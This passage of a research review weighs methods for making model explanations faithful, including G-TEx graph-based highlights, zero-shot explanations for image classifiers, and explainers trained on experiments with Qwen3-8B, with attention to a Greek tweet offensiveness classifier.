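2. Find the words that mattered to its prediction. Yuan and colleagues used attention weights from the part of the final attention layer that mattered most to the label. They highlighted single words, pairs of words from the two halves of the input, or pairs of phrases.
3. Turn the highlights into a graph, with a node for every word and lines connecting the highlighted ones.
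4. Insert a graph neural network, which passes information along these lines, three quarters of the way up the part of the model that reads the input. Then train the whole model to write a label and an explanation.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated G-TEx with the word-insertion test and report that it reduced unfaithfulness by up to 12.18 percentage points. That figure combines how often an insertion changed the label with how often the explanation then omitted the inserted word. Dividing the total by the omission rate separates the two:

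| Model and dataset | Label changed | Word omitted when label changed | Failures among all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 on e-SNLI, no highlights | 37% | 47.70% | 17.68% |
| T5 on e-SNLI, G-TEx with phrase pairs | 30% | 33.25% | 10.08% |
| BART on ComVE, no highlights | 77% | 91.09% | 70.50% |
| BART on ComVE, G-TEx with single words | 66% | 87.91% | 58.32% |

About ten points of the 12.18-point improvement for BART on ComVE came from inserted words changing the label less often. The explanations still omitted the inserted word in nearly nine out of ten cases. The e-SNLI result is better evidence for G-TEx, because the omission rate itself fell by more than 14 points.

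The type of highlight also affects the failure rate. For T5 on ComVE, single words lowered total failures from 68.96% to 57.48%, but word pairs and phrase pairs raised them to more than 76%. Yuan and colleagues also tried simply adding "The most important tokens are:" and the highlighted words to the input. With T5 on e-SNLI, this lowered failures to 14.71% for single words but raised them to 20.60% for word pairs. This version would be easy to add to the Greek pipeline, since BART's input is already a tweet followed by a fixed phrase.

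Yuan and colleagues' evaluation does not answer Siegel and colleagues' objection. It treats insertions that leave the label unchanged as uninformative, so its scores cannot show whether G-TEx explanations mention influential words selectively or just repeat more of the input. Their human evaluation found less redundant content, which is some evidence against mere repetition.

Another weakness is that the highlights come from the base model, while the finished model predicts its own label, possibly for different reasons. A developer with a fixed classifier could take both the highlights and the label from that classifier, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this. The explanation also can't be more faithful than the highlights, and attention is one of several ways to find them.

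### Comparing phrases with an image classifier's features

Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, criticise training a separate generator on human explanations, because the generator learns to write what annotators want. Their method for image classifiers uses no human explanations. An image classifier typically turns a picture into a list of numbers, its visual features, and compares them with a stored list for each class. Sammani and Deligiannis train a small network, in seconds, to map each class name to its stored list. The network can then convert any other phrase into a list of the same kind, and the method measures how strongly that phrase is associated with the picture's features.

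In Hendricks and colleagues' grebe example, the phrase "red eye" might score highly with one classifier and poorly with another, even if both chose the right species. The method therefore uses information that a class name alone does not provide. It also leaves the classifier unchanged. Sammani and Deligiannis applied it to 38 vision models.

A strong association does not prove that the feature decided the label. The classifier's features may encode a red eye that has little effect on its choice of species, and testing that would require changing the picture. The small network is also trained on class names but then applied to descriptions such as "red eye", which may be quite different. The method would be hard to adapt to the Greek tweets because the offensiveness classifier has only two labels, so the network would have only two training examples.

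### Training a model on the results of experiments

A generator can also learn about a particular model from experiments on it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a target model and trained explainer models to describe the results. One experiment used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end. They removed the hint, recorded whether the target's answer changed and what it changed to, and trained the explainer to predict both. In another experiment, called activation patching, they replaced some of the target's internal values with values from a different input and recorded the effect.

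The target was Qwen3-8B. The explainers were a copy of the same model, a different model of similar size (Llama-3.1-8B) and Qwen3-8B without any training on the task. The table shows how often each predicted the complete result correctly:

| Explainer | Removing the hint | Replacing internal values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

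The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. Asking a model why it gave an answer is therefore a poor substitute for training it on the facts. Llama's scores are more relevant to a pipeline with a separate generator. Llama could not inspect Qwen's internal values in the hint task, but after training on Qwen's behaviour it predicted the complete result more than half the time. The two-classifier argument does not apply to such an explainer, because it would have learned different results if trained on a different target.

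Li and colleagues attribute the trained Qwen model's advantage to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. On the hint task, the advantage may have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can answer the question as if the hint were absent and report that answer, which would predict Qwen's behaviour well without describing how Qwen works.

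In a third task, models described what individual internal features of Llama-3.1-8B represent, and a language model graded the descriptions from 0 to 100. The results suggest that being similar to Llama-3.1-8B matters more than being the same model. The trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained a converter between its internal values and those of Llama-3.1-8B.

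These explanations are also much narrower than a sentence about why a tweet is offensive. Each answers a fixed question, such as whether the output would change without the hint. Any errors in the experiments also carry over into the training data. Li and colleagues advise checking the explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

For Greek-BERT, the simplest check a developer could run is to delete each word of a tweet in turn and see whether the label changes. A 20-word tweet has 20 such versions, which a small classifier can label quickly. If deleting "clown" changes the label and deleting "minister" does not, the system can report this beside BART's justification, or the developer can use many such results to train BART. If a tweet contains two insults and either is enough for the label, the check would miss their effect unless the developer also deleted words in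 pairs, which would add 190 versions of a 20-word tweet.
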